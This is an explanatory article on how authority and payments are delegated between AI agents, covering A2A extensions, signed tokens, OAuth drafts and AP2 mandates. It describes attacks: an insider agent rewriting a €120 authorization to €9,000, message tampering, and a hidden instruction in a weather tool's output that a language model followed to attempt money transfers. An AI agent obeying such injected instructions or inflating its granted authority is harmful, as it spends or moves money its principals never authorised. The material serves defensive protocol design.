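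Permission for one file, or for one payment up to a fixed amount, would have been safer but would have meant more questions. The firm could reserve questions for actions it cannot undo and let the assistant handle the rest, but it can do this only for its own agents. If the agency's agent passes planted text to the hotel broker, the broker's agent may act on it without asking anyone at Dana's firm.

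## An experiment on authority passed through four agents

If the agency's agent passes a planted instruction to the hotel broker, the broker's agent could refuse it if it had a record of what Dana's firm had authorised. A2A doesn't provide that record. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, tested what the last agent in a chain would need to make that check in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*. They built a chain of four agents, added protections one at a time, and then tampered with the messages to see which changes the agents would accept.

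### A medical claim passed down a chain

The chain handles an invented medical claim. A reimbursement client starts the claim and sends it to a patient agent. The patient agent writes the authorization, a structured record of the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the insurance coverage, the treatment and the permitted action. It then sends the claim to a hospital agent, which validates it and passes it to an insurance agent for a decision.

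The insurance agent deals directly only with the hospital agent. It has to authenticate the request by checking whether the hospital agent sent exactly this request. It also has to verify inherited authority by checking whether the request stays within the limits the patient agent set earlier.

A system can succeed at one and still fail at the other. The hospital agent may send a genuine request for more than the patient agent allowed, or a stranger may copy a genuine authorization and attach it to their own request. Surapani and colleagues use the term "transitive delegation problem" for actions that a system can authenticate but can no longer connect to the original authorization. They add that part of this connection is often lost when one agent summarises a task for the next.

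### Four versions of the same chain

The researchers ran the claim through four versions of the chain. Each version kept the protections of the one before it and added another.

**Plain A2A.** The agents exchange the claim without any of the added checks. A message takes up 513 bytes.

Secure Passport is an A2A extension that attaches a "caller context" to a message, which tells the receiving agent about the sender. *Extensions in A2A* describes its purpose as quick personalisation. In MILO's example in *A2A Protocol Extension*, an agent booking a flight attaches its user's preferred currency and loyalty tier. The context must contain the caller's ID and a free-form set of data, while a session ID and a signature are optional. An early version of the extension's sample code counted a passport as verified if the signature field contained anything.

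Donno and colleagues required the hospital agent to sign its context, and the insurance agent to check the signature and compare the caller's ID with the one it expects. This proves that the hospital agent wrote the context, but not that the patient agent authorised the claim. The signature also does not cover the text of the request.

**Authorization evidence.** A2A does not define a credential tied to a task, as AGNTCY points out, so the researchers designed their own evidence to travel down the chain. It contains:

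- the ID of the agent where the authority began, and a digest of that agent's context
- a digest of the authorization
- the delegation path, a list of who delegated to whom
- the times of issue and expiry
- a nonce, which is a value that a receiver accepts only once
- the version of the format

The prototype protects the evidence with an HMAC, a short code computed from a text and a secret key. Someone who changes the text but doesn't have the key cannot produce the right code. Every component that creates or checks the evidence has the same key.

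The insurance agent recomputes the digest of the authorization it received and compares it with the one in the evidence. It then checks that the path lists the expected agents in order, with the insurance agent last, that the evidence has not expired, and that the nonce is new.

Each sender now signs an envelope that names the sender, the receiver, the message and the time. The envelope also contains its own nonce and digests of the request's text and most important attachments, including the passport and the evidence. The signature proves that the hospital agent sent this request, with these attachments, to the insurance agent.

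| Version | What the receiver can now verify | Total message size | Median processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | None of the points below | 513 bytes | 0.02 ms |
| + Secure Passport | Who wrote the caller's context | 996 bytes | 1.09 ms |
| + authorization evidence | That nobody without the key changed the authorization or the path | 2,893 bytes | 3.00 ms |
| + signed requests | Who sent this exact request, and to whom | 3,870 bytes | 5.11 ms |

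The evidence adds the most data, 1,897 bytes. The full version took a median of about 5 milliseconds, though the slowest 5% of runs took more than 13 milliseconds.

The request and the evidence need separate nonces because one authorization can be sent in several requests. Suppose the hospital agent submits a claim twice, signing each request with a new nonce. Both requests are authentic, but the insurance agent rejects the second because it has already accepted the authorization's nonce. The same check at the airline would stop the agency's agent from buying Dana a second seat after a lost connection, even if the agent signed a new request.

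If any check fails, the receiving agent neither acts on the request nor forwards it. This works in the experiment because all four agents run the same checks. A2A lets agents ignore extensions they do not support, so a sender could attach evidence that the receiving agent never reads. An insurer that depended on the evidence would have to mark the extension as required on its Agent Card and reject requests without it.

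### Fourteen rejections and one acceptance

The researchers tried 15 kinds of tampering, counting a change to each of the five fields of the authorization separately.

| Tampering | Number | What caught it |
|---|---|---|
| A false sender, or changes to the request's text, passport or evidence | 4 | The signed request |
| A changed amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment or action | 5 | The digest of the authorization |
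| An unexpected agent in the path, or a different final recipient | 2 | The path check |
| An extra permission for the hospital agent | 1 | **Nothing** |
| A request sent twice | 1 | The request's nonce |
| Evidence used twice, or after it expired | 2 | The authorization's nonce and the expiry time |

Secure Passport's own signature check decided none of the 15 results. When the researchers altered the passport, the signed request exposed the change first. The experiment therefore shows the passport's overhead, but gives little evidence of how much security it adds once agents sign their requests.

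The researchers also ran each version 100 times without tampering, and the agents accepted all 400 claims. They ran five of the attacks (a false sender, altered text, altered attachments, a repeated request and repeated evidence) 100 times each, and the agents rejected all 500 attempts.

The 500 rejections are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they came from five attacks run 100 times each. The checks are ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating an attack tests the code's consistency and speed. Donno and colleagues warn that the repetitions do not estimate the chance of detecting other attacks. The five attacks also came from the 14 that the checks could stop, so they did not include the extra permission, which got through.

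### A permission that grew along the way

Attenuation is the rule that each delegate receives no more authority than its delegator had. If Scope(i) is the set of actions that the agent at step i may take, the rule is:

Scope(i+1) ⊆ Scope(i), for every step i

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. If the rule holds at every hop, the last agent's permissions lie within the first agent's, however long the chain is. The rule also covers spending limits, because every purchase allowed by "any economy flight under €500" is also allowed by "any economy flight under €600".

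In the test that succeeded, the researchers added the `approve_reimbursement` permission to those the patient agent passed to the hospital agent. The path check accepted the change because it compares the participants, their order and the final recipient, none of which had changed. It does not compare one agent's permissions with the next agent's.

Donno and colleagues tested the path check by itself. They caution that an attacker without the evidence key could not exploit this gap in the full system. The HMAC covers the path, so the code would no longer match if an outsider changed the path. The gap matters when a participant with the key grants too much authority, deliberately or because of a fault.

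If all the agents use the same list of permission names, a few lines of code could compare permissions and close the gap. The comparison is harder when agents describe permissions differently. If the patient agent grants "handle this claim" and the hospital agent wants to approve a reimbursement, software can't tell whether the first includes the second unless someone has defined both. Surapani and colleagues consider it an open problem to describe a task's scope precisely enough for machines to compare and simply enough for users to understand. They list narrowing permissions at each hop among the ideas early designs share, but say there are too few sources to call this a consensus.

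Attenuation limits what each agent in a chain may do, but it does not cap the total when authority is split between agents. Suppose Dana's assistant gives two travel agencies the same €600 limit so that they can search in parallel. Each agency's permission is no broader than the assistant's, but if both buy a ticket, the firm spends up to €1,200. The firm would need a running total for both purchases, or a rule that only one agency may buy.

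### How €120 became €9,000

The researchers then had the hospital agent act as a dishonest insider. It held its own private key for signing requests and the shared key for the evidence, as the design intended.

1. The patient agent writes an authorization for up to €120. It puts a digest of the authorization in the evidence and protects the evidence with the shared key.
2. The hospital agent changes the maximum from €120 to €9,000 and computes a new digest to match.
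3. It adds its normal entry to the path, recording that it has delegated to the insurance agent. Adding an entry changes the evidence, so the hospital agent computes a new HMAC with the shared key, as it would for an honest claim.
4. It creates a new caller context and signs the request with its own private key.
5. The insurance agent checks the signature, the context, the HMAC, the digest and the path. Every check succeeds, and so do the insurance application's own checks.

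The insurance agent rejected a changed amount in the earlier test because that attacker could not compute a new HMAC. A valid HMAC proves that a person or program with the key produced the evidence, but not which one, or that the authorization is the one the patient agent wrote. Elsewhere, Prakash objects to shared secrets because they make "every verifier a potential forger". Here that includes the insurance agent, which needs the key to check claims and could use it to fabricate them.

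The signature on the request does not help, because the hospital agent did send a request for €9,000. An investigator could later use the signature to prove that it did, but the insurance agent has no reason to suspect anything when the claim arrives.

One shared key would be even less suitable for Dana's trip. The agency has many corporate customers and deals with many airlines. If they all used the same key, any customer could forge an authorization from any other. Using a separate key for each chain would limit the damage to one chain, but the agency would still have the key to every chain it took part in.

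Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's signature throughout the chain, having each agent sign its own delegation, or using credentials whose permissions a holder can narrow but not widen, such as macaroons. The fourth version already contains part of the first remedy, because the patient agent signs its request to the hospital agent, including the authorization for €120. If the hospital agent had to forward this signed request, the insurance agent could check it with the patient agent's public key and see the original amount. But the messages would be longer, and the insurance agent would also see whatever else the patient agent had sent to the hospital.

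A design needs both attenuation and the originator's signature. If the insurance agent only compared permissions, the hospital agent could rewrite both the patient agent's limit and its own so that they agreed. If the insurance agent only checked signatures, it would accept a permission that the hospital agent had openly signed, even if that permission was wider than the one the hospital agent had received.

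Even then, the signatures could be traced back only to the patient agent, because it writes the authorization. The evidence records the user's delegation to the patient agent as a symbolic entry. If planted text caused the patient agent to authorize €9,000, every later check would confirm that amount. None of the 15 attacks involved planted text.

### What the prototype left out

All four agents ran on one Windows computer, in Python, with a pre-release version of A2A's software. The timings cover local security processing and exclude the network, encrypted connections, finding other agents and storing data. A company could use them to estimate how much time the checks add, but not how long a claim would take between real institutions.

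The path was also fixed, and all the participants knew it in advance, so the insurance agent could compare the path it received with the one it expected. The airline would have no expected path for Dana's trip, because the agency serves thousands of customers and may bring in a broker while it works. The airline could check that each entry in the path leads to the next and that the last one names it, but it would need another rule to decide whether an unfamiliar broker belonged there.

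Each agent started with the others' public keys. The researchers left out how organisations would distribute, replace or cancel keys. A real hospital would have to manage keys this way with every insurer, and an insurer would need a way to learn that a hospital's key had been stolen.

Each program kept its record of used nonces in memory and lost it on a restart, so unexpired evidence could be accepted a second time. The researchers did not test two copies of a claim arriving at the same moment, or at two instances of the insurance agent that kept separate records. They also left out recovery from failures. If the insurance agent accepts a claim and its reply gets lost, a legitimate retry looks the same as a replay, so the agent should be able to return its earlier decision without paying again.

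### Other measurements of delegated authority

Three other studies from 2026 measured delegation between agents, and all found that it added fairly little computing overhead. Prakash tested AIP, a protocol in which each delegate adds a signed entry to a token, on a chain of agents running the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time, which implies a run of about 2.7 seconds. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes.

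The sizes and times are hard to compare across the studies. Donno and colleagues measured a chain of only one length, so their figure of 1,897 bytes of evidence does not show how much each hop adds. Programming language also affects the times. Prakash's software checked a simple token in 0.189 milliseconds in Python and 0.049 in Rust, and the Norwegian prototype used Python.

Prakash also reports that AIP rejected all 600 attacks in his tests, across six categories. AIP rejects any entry that widens the permissions before it, a comparison that the Norwegian path check lacks. But Prakash designed both the protocol and the attacks, so the result shows that AIP withstands the misuse he anticipated. Donno and colleagues also attacked their own design, but reported two ways to defeat it.

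*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) measures the effect of a longer delegation chain, which the Norwegian study does not. Across 1,200 requests, each extra level of delegation added about 14 milliseconds because the verifier had to check one more signature, scope and validity period. Requests with three levels averaged under 80 milliseconds from end to end. The prototype processed all the requests successfully, but this does not measure how well it resists attacks.

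*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) compared checking only the latest sender with checking the whole signed record of a task. Checking only the sender was faster, but both checks took negligible time compared with the time agents spent waiting for language models, so companies have little reason to skip the full check to save time.

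The same study examined who is to blame when a check fails. An auditing program that reviewed the records afterwards found nearly all the attackers, including subtle ones. But a signature check that failed during a task identified only the link between two agents, either of which could have caused the fault. The system blamed both, so half of the agents it blamed were innocent. An insurer that rejected a claim for this reason would know that something had gone wrong between the patient agent and the hospital agent, but would need other records to find out which was responsible.

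## Signed delegation credentials and recognition between institutions

The insurance agent in the Norwegian experiment accepted a forged limit because every agent in the chain held the same secret key. Other designs avoid this by having a trusted server vouch for the chain or by giving each party its own private key. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) reports that the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect login standard, has called delegation between agents a priority and found that current protocols struggle to represent an agent that creates sub-agents or works for several principals at once.

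### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth already has a way to pass authority along. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard also known as RFC 8693, lets a server trade the token it received for a new one that works at the next service. Suppose Dana's assistant sends the agency a token that names Dana. The agency's agent presents that token to an authorization server, together with its own credentials and the address of the airline's booking service. The authorization server checks all this against its policy and issues a token for the airline. A shortened version might look like this:

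```
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.airline.example",
  "sub": "dana@firm.example",
  "scope": "book_flight",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent@agency.example",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant@firm.example" }
  }
}
```

The first two lines name the issuer and the audience, and the outer `sub` (subject) is Dana. The `act` (actor) entry names the party now acting for her, and the `act` inside it names the previous one. The airline can see from this token that the request passed from Dana's assistant to the agency's agent.

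However, the standard limits how the airline may use the history. When the airline decides whether to allow the booking, it must consider only the token's main entries and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so even if the airline had blocked Dana's assistant after a break-in, it could not refuse this booking just because the assistant appears in the history. The rule is sensible because the authorization server signs the whole token, but the earlier actors do not sign their own entries, so the history is only as reliable as that server's records.

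An `act` entry also identifies only a party, so it cannot contain a single hop's expiry time or spending limit, such as the firm's €600 limit.

Token exchange can record the original chain in nested `act` entries, so Prakash's claim that it leaves no record is too strong. But Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain over several exchanges, so one authorization server may keep the history and the next may drop it.

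### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

With token exchange, the agency has to contact an authorization server whenever it wants a narrower token to hand on. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the agency narrow the token by itself. Suppose the airline gives the agency a macaroon that allows bookings. The airline computes a code from the macaroon's identifier and its own secret key k, using the same HMAC function as the Norwegian prototype. The agency can then add restrictions, called caveats, by using each code as the key for the next one:

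- s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "economy only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "price under €600")

If the agency hands the work to a subcontractor, it passes on the identifier, both caveats and s₂. The subcontractor can add a caveat, but to remove the price limit it would need s₁, which it cannot work out from s₂. The airline knows k, so it can recompute the whole sequence and check that the booking satisfies every caveat. The agency still has the macaroon without the caveats, so the caveats bind only later recipients.

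Any other system that checks the macaroon would also need the key k, and could then forge one. A caveat can state any condition that the checking service can evaluate, including time limits and budgets, though Prakash also says caveats are too simple for these.

Biscuit tokens do the same job with public keys. A Biscuit is a series of signed blocks, each containing a public key for the next block. The holder receives the private key that matches the last of these public keys and can use it to sign one more block. To remove a block, the holder would need the private key for that position, which the previous holder did not pass on. Anyone can check the token with the issuer's public key, but that key can't be used to forge one. The blocks can contain rules in a logic language called Datalog, and a request must satisfy every block's rules.

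### The Agent Identity Protocol

Biscuit is only a token format, so two companies using it would still have to agree on how to name agents and where to put the token in a message. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) specifies both. For a single hop, it uses a 356-byte JSON Web Token (JWT), an ordinary signed token. For longer chains, it uses a Biscuit, which might contain three blocks for Dana's trip.

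| Block | Signed by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Dana's firm | Search and book flights and hotels, spend up to €600, delegate at most 3 times, expires in 30 minutes |
| Delegation | Dana's assistant | The agency's agent may search and book flights, up to €600, for "customer meeting in Lisbon" |
| Completion | The agency's agent | Task completed, €590 spent, digest of the ticket |

AIP's budget field is in US dollars, so the firm would have to convert its limit. Plain Biscuit uses a new key for each block, which proves that nobody has removed a block but not who added it. In AIP, each agent signs with its own key. The completion block is optional, and by default it is the agency's own claim about its work. The assistant or an outside auditor can add a signature to confirm the result.

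An agent's name in AIP is either a web address or a public key. If the name is a web address, the airline downloads a list of the firm's keys from the firm's domain. An agent that exists for only a few minutes can use its public key as its name, so nobody has to look anything up.

An agent sends the token in an extra HTTP header when it calls an MCP server, and in a task's metadata when it sends work over A2A. It can announce its AIP identity on its Agent Card. An MCP server can require a token and reply with one of nine error codes, which distinguish, for example, an expired token from one without the necessary scope. Neither protocol includes AIP, so the airline would have to install software to check the token.

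Prakash also tried his six kinds of attack on an ordinary signed JWT.

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary JWT |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the permission | Rejected | Rejected |
| Presenting an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Presenting a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Altering the token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating more often than allowed | Rejected | **Accepted** |
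| Leaving the purpose of a delegation blank | Rejected | **Accepted** |

AIP's advantage comes entirely from the last two rows, which test rules that AIP has and a JWT does not. The rule about purpose is also weak protection, because an agent can hide what it is doing by stating a vague or false purpose. A comparison with a real OAuth system, which Prakash lists as future work, would be more informative.

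The tokens add little overhead. A plain MCP call over a local connection took 0.301 milliseconds, compared with 0.523 with the short token and 0.481 with a Biscuit. With five delegations, the token was about 2.2 to 2.4 kilobytes and took less than a millisecond to check. These tests ran on one machine, so they don't include the time the airline would need to fetch the firm's keys over the internet.

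AIP would not prevent the agency from buying two seats. The token contains a spending limit, but nobody keeps a running total of the spending. The airline would also accept the same token again until the token expired, unless the airline added its own check, such as the single-use numbers in the Norwegian prototype.

### Recording what a person authorised

Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) concentrates on linking an agent's last action to the person who authorised the work. Dalugoda, of the company Helixar, has published it as an Internet-Draft with working software. A token for Dana's trip would have these parts:

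| Part | Content for Dana's trip |
|---|---|
| Header | A session number and an expiry time, 24 hours away by default |
| Principal | Dana, by name or by an internal number |
| Scope | "Economy return to Lisbon, under €600", the tools allowed and the maximum number of hops |
| Chain, hop 1 | Dana's assistant: "ask the agency to book" |
| Chain, hop 2 | The agency's agent: "buy a seat at €590" |
| Signature | The firm's, over everything except the chain |

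Each hop has its own signature, which covers the firm's signature and all the hops before it. The airline can run seven checks offline using only the firm's public key, the session number and the current time. HDP provides weaker guarantees than AIP because it records the scope but does not enforce it. To hold the booking to €600, the airline would have to read the sentence stating the scope and compare the price itself.

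The first version signs every hop with the issuer's key. Dalugoda acknowledges that a signature therefore shows only that the issuer recorded the hop, not that a particular agent made it. This is a serious limitation between companies, because the agency would have to either ask Dana's firm to sign each hop or hold the firm's private key, which would let it rewrite the price limit as the hospital agent did. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in the next version.

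Dalugoda also claims that the signatures reveal any removed hop, which is true of a middle hop because later signatures cover it. But no later signature covers the last hop, so an agent can delete it and leave a shorter chain that passes every check. The agency could hide a broker's involvement this way. Dalugoda reports no attack tests.

Few companies use anything of this kind yet. Dalugoda cites the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which found that only one of 30 deployed agent systems, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

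### What the IETF is working on

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the standards behind OAuth. Its OAuth working group has adopted *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, or ID-JAG (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft for access between organisations. The draft builds on single sign-on, where an employee logs in once with the company's identity provider and can then use many applications.

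Suppose the agency already lets employees of Dana's firm log in through the firm's identity provider. Dana's assistant shows the identity provider proof of her login and asks for a grant to use at the agency. The identity provider signs one that might read:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "sub": "employee-4821",
  "aud": "https://login.agency.example",
  "client_id": "firm-travel-assistant",
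  "scope": "book_trip"
}
```

(A real grant also has a unique number, a time of issue and an expiry time.) The assistant takes the grant to the agency's authorization server, which applies its own policy and issues its own access token. Dana does not see a consent page. The firm's identity provider decides whether the assistant may connect, whereas in an ordinary OAuth login the connection isn't visible to it. If both services had used ID-JAG, Vercel's security staff would have had a say in its employee's "Allow All" connection. The grant can also include structured details of what the user permits, such as a price limit.

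ID-JAG would work for the first hop of Dana's trip but not the second. The draft depends on the receiving side already accepting logins from her firm's identity provider, and the airline has no reason to do so.

Other drafts address how a token should describe an agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to use the `act` entry. It separates the registered program, the person who authorised the request and the actor using that authority, which systems easily confuse. The ID-JAG draft has moved in the same direction. Aaron Parecki (2026) told the working group in April that the new revision no longer discouraged clients from sending a separate token for the actor.

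Prakash reviewed two further lines of work in March 2026. The first, transaction tokens, keeps the original principal's identity attached to a request as it passes through several services. The tokens are designed for services inside one trust domain, and later services receive the same authority as earlier ones. The second comes from WIMSE, an IETF group that works on identities for software, where a draft by Ni and Liu binds an agent's identity to its owner's. King and colleagues see a practical benefit, because a company could apply its existing rules on employees' permissions and then add limits for each employee's agent. Prakash objects that the draft covers only two parties, not a chain of delegation. Prakash also noted that a more ambitious draft, which combines several of these parts, had only the words "TODO Security" in its authorization section.

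| Proposal | Standing at the IETF | Latest known version | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID-JAG | Adopted by the OAuth working group | 21 May 2026 | 22 November 2026 |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Individual draft | 30 April 2026 | 1 November 2026 |
| Verifiable actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | Individual draft | 15 June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
| HDP (Dalugoda) | Individual draft | March 2026 | Six months after publication, unless renewed |

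RFC 8693 is the only finished standard among these designs, and the only one that requires a receiving system to ignore the delegation history when deciding on access.

### Recognition between institutions

All these tokens raise the same difficulty for the airline, which needs a reason to accept a signature from a firm it has never dealt with. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, proposes a formal procedure. (His protocol shares its initials with IBM's ACP but is unrelated to it.) Each institution registers its public key with an authority called a trust anchor, and signs its agents' permissions with the matching private key. The permission that Dana's assistant passes to the agency's agent might look like this, with an invented capability name:

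```
{
  "iss": "<Dana's assistant>",
  "sub": "<the agency's agent>",
  "cap": ["acp:cap:travel.book"],
  "res": "airline.example/flights",
  "exp": 1791374400,
  "deleg": { "allowed": true, "max_depth": 1 },
  "parent_hash": "<digest of the firm's token>",
  "sig": "<signature>"
}
```

The `parent_hash` entry ties this token to the one the firm issued to the assistant, and the new token may not grant more than the earlier one. To use the new token, the agency's agent must hold it and also sign a random challenge from the airline, together with the details of its request. The challenge is valid for 30 seconds.

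If the firm and the airline use the same trust anchor, the airline can look up the firm's key there. If they use different ones, the two authorities must first sign a mutual recognition agreement that states its scope and duration. Recognition is non-transitive, so if authority A recognises B and B recognises C, A and C still need their own agreement. According to Fernandez, this rule is meant to prevent uncontrolled growth in the number of parties each authority trusts.

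The rule avoids a weakness of chains of partners, where a firm depends on an airline that only its travel agency has assessed. But it requires a separate agreement for each pair of authorities, so n authorities need n(n − 1)/2 agreements for all of them to recognise one another. If recognition were transitive, n − 1 would be enough.

| Authorities | Agreements needed | Agreements if recognition were transitive |
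|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 199 |

Sharing authorities keeps the number of agreements down. If 200 companies registered with four authorities, the authorities would need six agreements with one another. An airline could not negotiate separately with every corporate customer of every agency, so in practice some industry body would have to run a shared authority.

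Non-transitive recognition also does not stop companies from depending on strangers. If the airline does not recognise the firm, the agency can still book under its own account, as it does now, and the airline still has to take the agency's word.

### Who runs the root of trust

A trust anchor's operator decides which companies can take part. It could register an impostor by mistake, or refuse a competitor of its owners. Fernandez acknowledges that each participant has to obtain the authority's public key through a separate channel, and that the protocol gives no cryptographic protection if an attacker substitutes a false key at that point.

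AIP relies on web domains rather than a central authority, so whoever controls the firm's domain can publish keys in its name. An attacker who can replace the firm's key file can list a new public key and sign the file with the matching private key, much as an impostor can sign a false Agent Card. Prakash argues that the signature would expose a forgery because the attacker would not have the firm's private key, but this works only if the airline already knows the firm's real public key. HDP has the same weakness if the airline gets the key from the firm's website.

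King and colleagues leave each trust domain to define its own anchors and the credentials it accepts. This suits organisations with contracts between them, such as the firm and the agency, but it gives the firm and the airline no common starting point.

### Cancelling a permission that is already in use

Suppose Dana's firm issues a 30-minute AIP token at 10:00 and the customer cancels the Lisbon meeting at 10:05. The firm has no reliable way to withdraw the token, so the agency's agent can still buy a ticket until 10:30. AIP lets a company publish a list of cancelled keys, but Prakash's software does not check it. An HDP token with the default lifetime would let the agent buy a ticket until the next morning, although Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes for sensitive work.

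Short lifetimes work badly with A2A tasks, which can take days. The agency would need a new token from the firm every half hour, and the firm's system would have to be online to issue it. Each renewal does give the firm a chance to refuse, and HDP provides for a new token that refers to the old one, so an auditor can follow how the permission changed.

In Fernandez's alternative, an institution that cancels a token also invalidates every token derived from it, so the firm could stop the agency and any subcontractor at once. This works only if the airline checks for cancellations. If the revocation service is down, the airline must either refuse honest customers or accept a permission that the firm may have withdrawn. Dalugoda criticises the competing Intent Provenance Protocol for making agents consult a central registry before every action, but a system that checks tokens offline cannot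 learn of cancellations.

A stolen institutional key is worse, because a thief's tokens look the same as genuine ones until the airline learns that the firm has revoked the key. Fernandez accepts that revocation cannot undo what the thief has already done. In travel, a thief could book many tickets before anyone discovers the theft.

For ordinary bookings, credentials that expire after a few minutes are the better choice because they keep working when a registry fails. A large or irreversible purchase justifies a live registry check at the moment of payment, and the airline should refuse the purchase if the registry doesn't respond.

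### What the chain reveals

A record that lets the airline trace a booking back to Dana also reveals information about her. AIP requires a reason for each delegation, and if her assistant includes the customer's name there, everyone who receives the token can read it. The chain also names the agency's subcontractors, as detailed provenance records would. HDP tokens are signed but not encrypted. A company can remove Dana's details before forwarding a token, but the signature then fails and the token is useful only as a record.

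Issuers do better to leave details out from the start. RFC 8693 allows a token to identify the user by a pseudonym and advises issuers to include as little as necessary. The airline needs Dana's name for the ticket, but a subcontractor comparing fares does not. Prasad and colleagues define six ways to present a chain, some of which disclose only part of it to each recipient. However, a recipient who sees less can also check less. For example, an airline that wants to refuse requests involving a particular broker has to know which brokers were involved.

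### A valid permission, badly used

A signature does not show that a purchase is a good idea. The non-refundable seat that Dana's finance department would have rejected would pass every check in an AIP token. Prakash says AIP cannot prevent misuse within a granted scope, and Dalugoda leaves that question to the applications. HDP also cannot detect an injected instruction that makes a legitimate agent record a real hop with a misleading summary.

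Fernandez tries to catch some of these cases by scoring each request from 0 to 100. The score adds points for the type of action, the sensitivity of the resource, the circumstances and the agent's recent behaviour. At the standard setting, the system approves requests that score up to 39, sends those that score 40 to 69 to a person, and refuses those that score 70 or more. In one test, an agent made 500 payment requests that each scored 35. A system that looked at each request separately approved all of them. Fernandez's system, which took earlier requests into account, approved two, then referred requests to a person and began refusing them after 11. An honest agency that booked many seats quickly might hit the same limit.

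Another test used a real language model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, and hid an instruction to transfer money in the results of a weather tool. The model followed the instruction twice, and the system blocked both transfers. The system also blocked a legitimate $50 transfer to a savings account, because it gave every transfer from that class of account a score of 80. It had blocked the earlier transfers for the same reason, without recognising the attack.

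Fernandez also found that an attacker who knows the scoring rules can keep every request below the limits. The score does not depend on whether the trip makes sense, so a seat to a cancelled meeting scores the same as a seat to a real one. A narrower permission would do more than scoring. If the firm had authorised only one refundable seat on one date, the airline could have rejected the non-refundable fare without judging anyone's intentions. Payment mandates try to limit purchases in the same way.

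## Payment mandates and Amazon's block on Meta's shopping agent

When an agent buys the wrong thing, somebody loses money, so payment companies have to settle who authorised what. The long-standing rules for card payments assume that a person chose the goods and clicked "buy". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) replaces the click with signed records called mandates. Google launched AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 supporting firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. AP2 can extend A2A or the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles catalogues, baskets and orders.

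### What the user and the merchant sign

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles, and one company may fill several of them. The shopping agent finds the goods and fills a basket. The merchant sells them, and its payment processor collects the money. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reviews and approves what the agent proposes.

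AP2 does not allow a language model to run the trusted surface, because it treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so AP2 tries to limit the damage.

The user signs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that move it. If Dana is present, a purchase works like this:

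1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a description of it, including the price.
2. The trusted surface shows Dana the basket and the payment. She confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates with her key.
3. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
4. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the basket it signed.
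5. The processor checks the payment mandate and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain a digest of the merchant's signed basket, so a thief cannot attach Dana's payment approval to a different basket. UCP also requires the checkout mandate to include the merchant's authorization, which ties the two parties' signatures together.

If Dana wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she signs "open" mandates, which name the agent's public key and set conditions such as the acceptable items, the permitted merchants and a maximum price. When the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks the goods against Dana's conditions, and the credential provider checks the payment. Either must treat a condition it doesn't recognise as failed,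 and can ask for Dana to come back and approve the purchase herself.

A shopping agent cannot raise Dana's limit because it has no access to the key that signed the open mandate. This fixes the weakness that let the hospital agent in the Norwegian experiment turn €120 into €9,000.

### What the payment network sees

The payment mandate contains the merchant's name, the amount, the payment method and the digest of the basket, but does not list the goods. A card network that receives it can see that Dana paid a shoe shop $199, but not which shoes she bought.

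| Party | What it checks when Dana is away |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The items, the quantity and the shop meet Dana's conditions |
| Credential provider, and sometimes the card network | The amount, the payee and the card meet her conditions |
| Merchant's payment processor | The payment belongs to this basket |

The division protects Dana's privacy, but only the merchant, which gains from the sale, compares the goods with what she authorised. The credential provider and the network rely on that check. If Dana complains, an investigator can use the digest to match the two mandates, but AP2 has no automated way for her bank to obtain the checkout mandate, and perhaps only the merchant or the shopping agent has kept it.

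### Where AP2 still relies on trust

In AP2, the "user's signature" may come from the company that provides the agent. In one version of the protocol, a bank or other issuer gives Dana a digital credential, and she signs the mandates with her own key. In the other, the agent's provider shows her a confirmation page and signs with the provider's key. This is simpler because Dana needs no credential, but the merchant has to decide which providers to trust. If the agent makes a mistake, its provider has also produced the main evidence of what Dana approved.

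AP2 also relies on the agent's operator to prevent duplicate purchases. The agent must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it has received a signed rejection of the first. The credential provider, the network and the processor may refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to.

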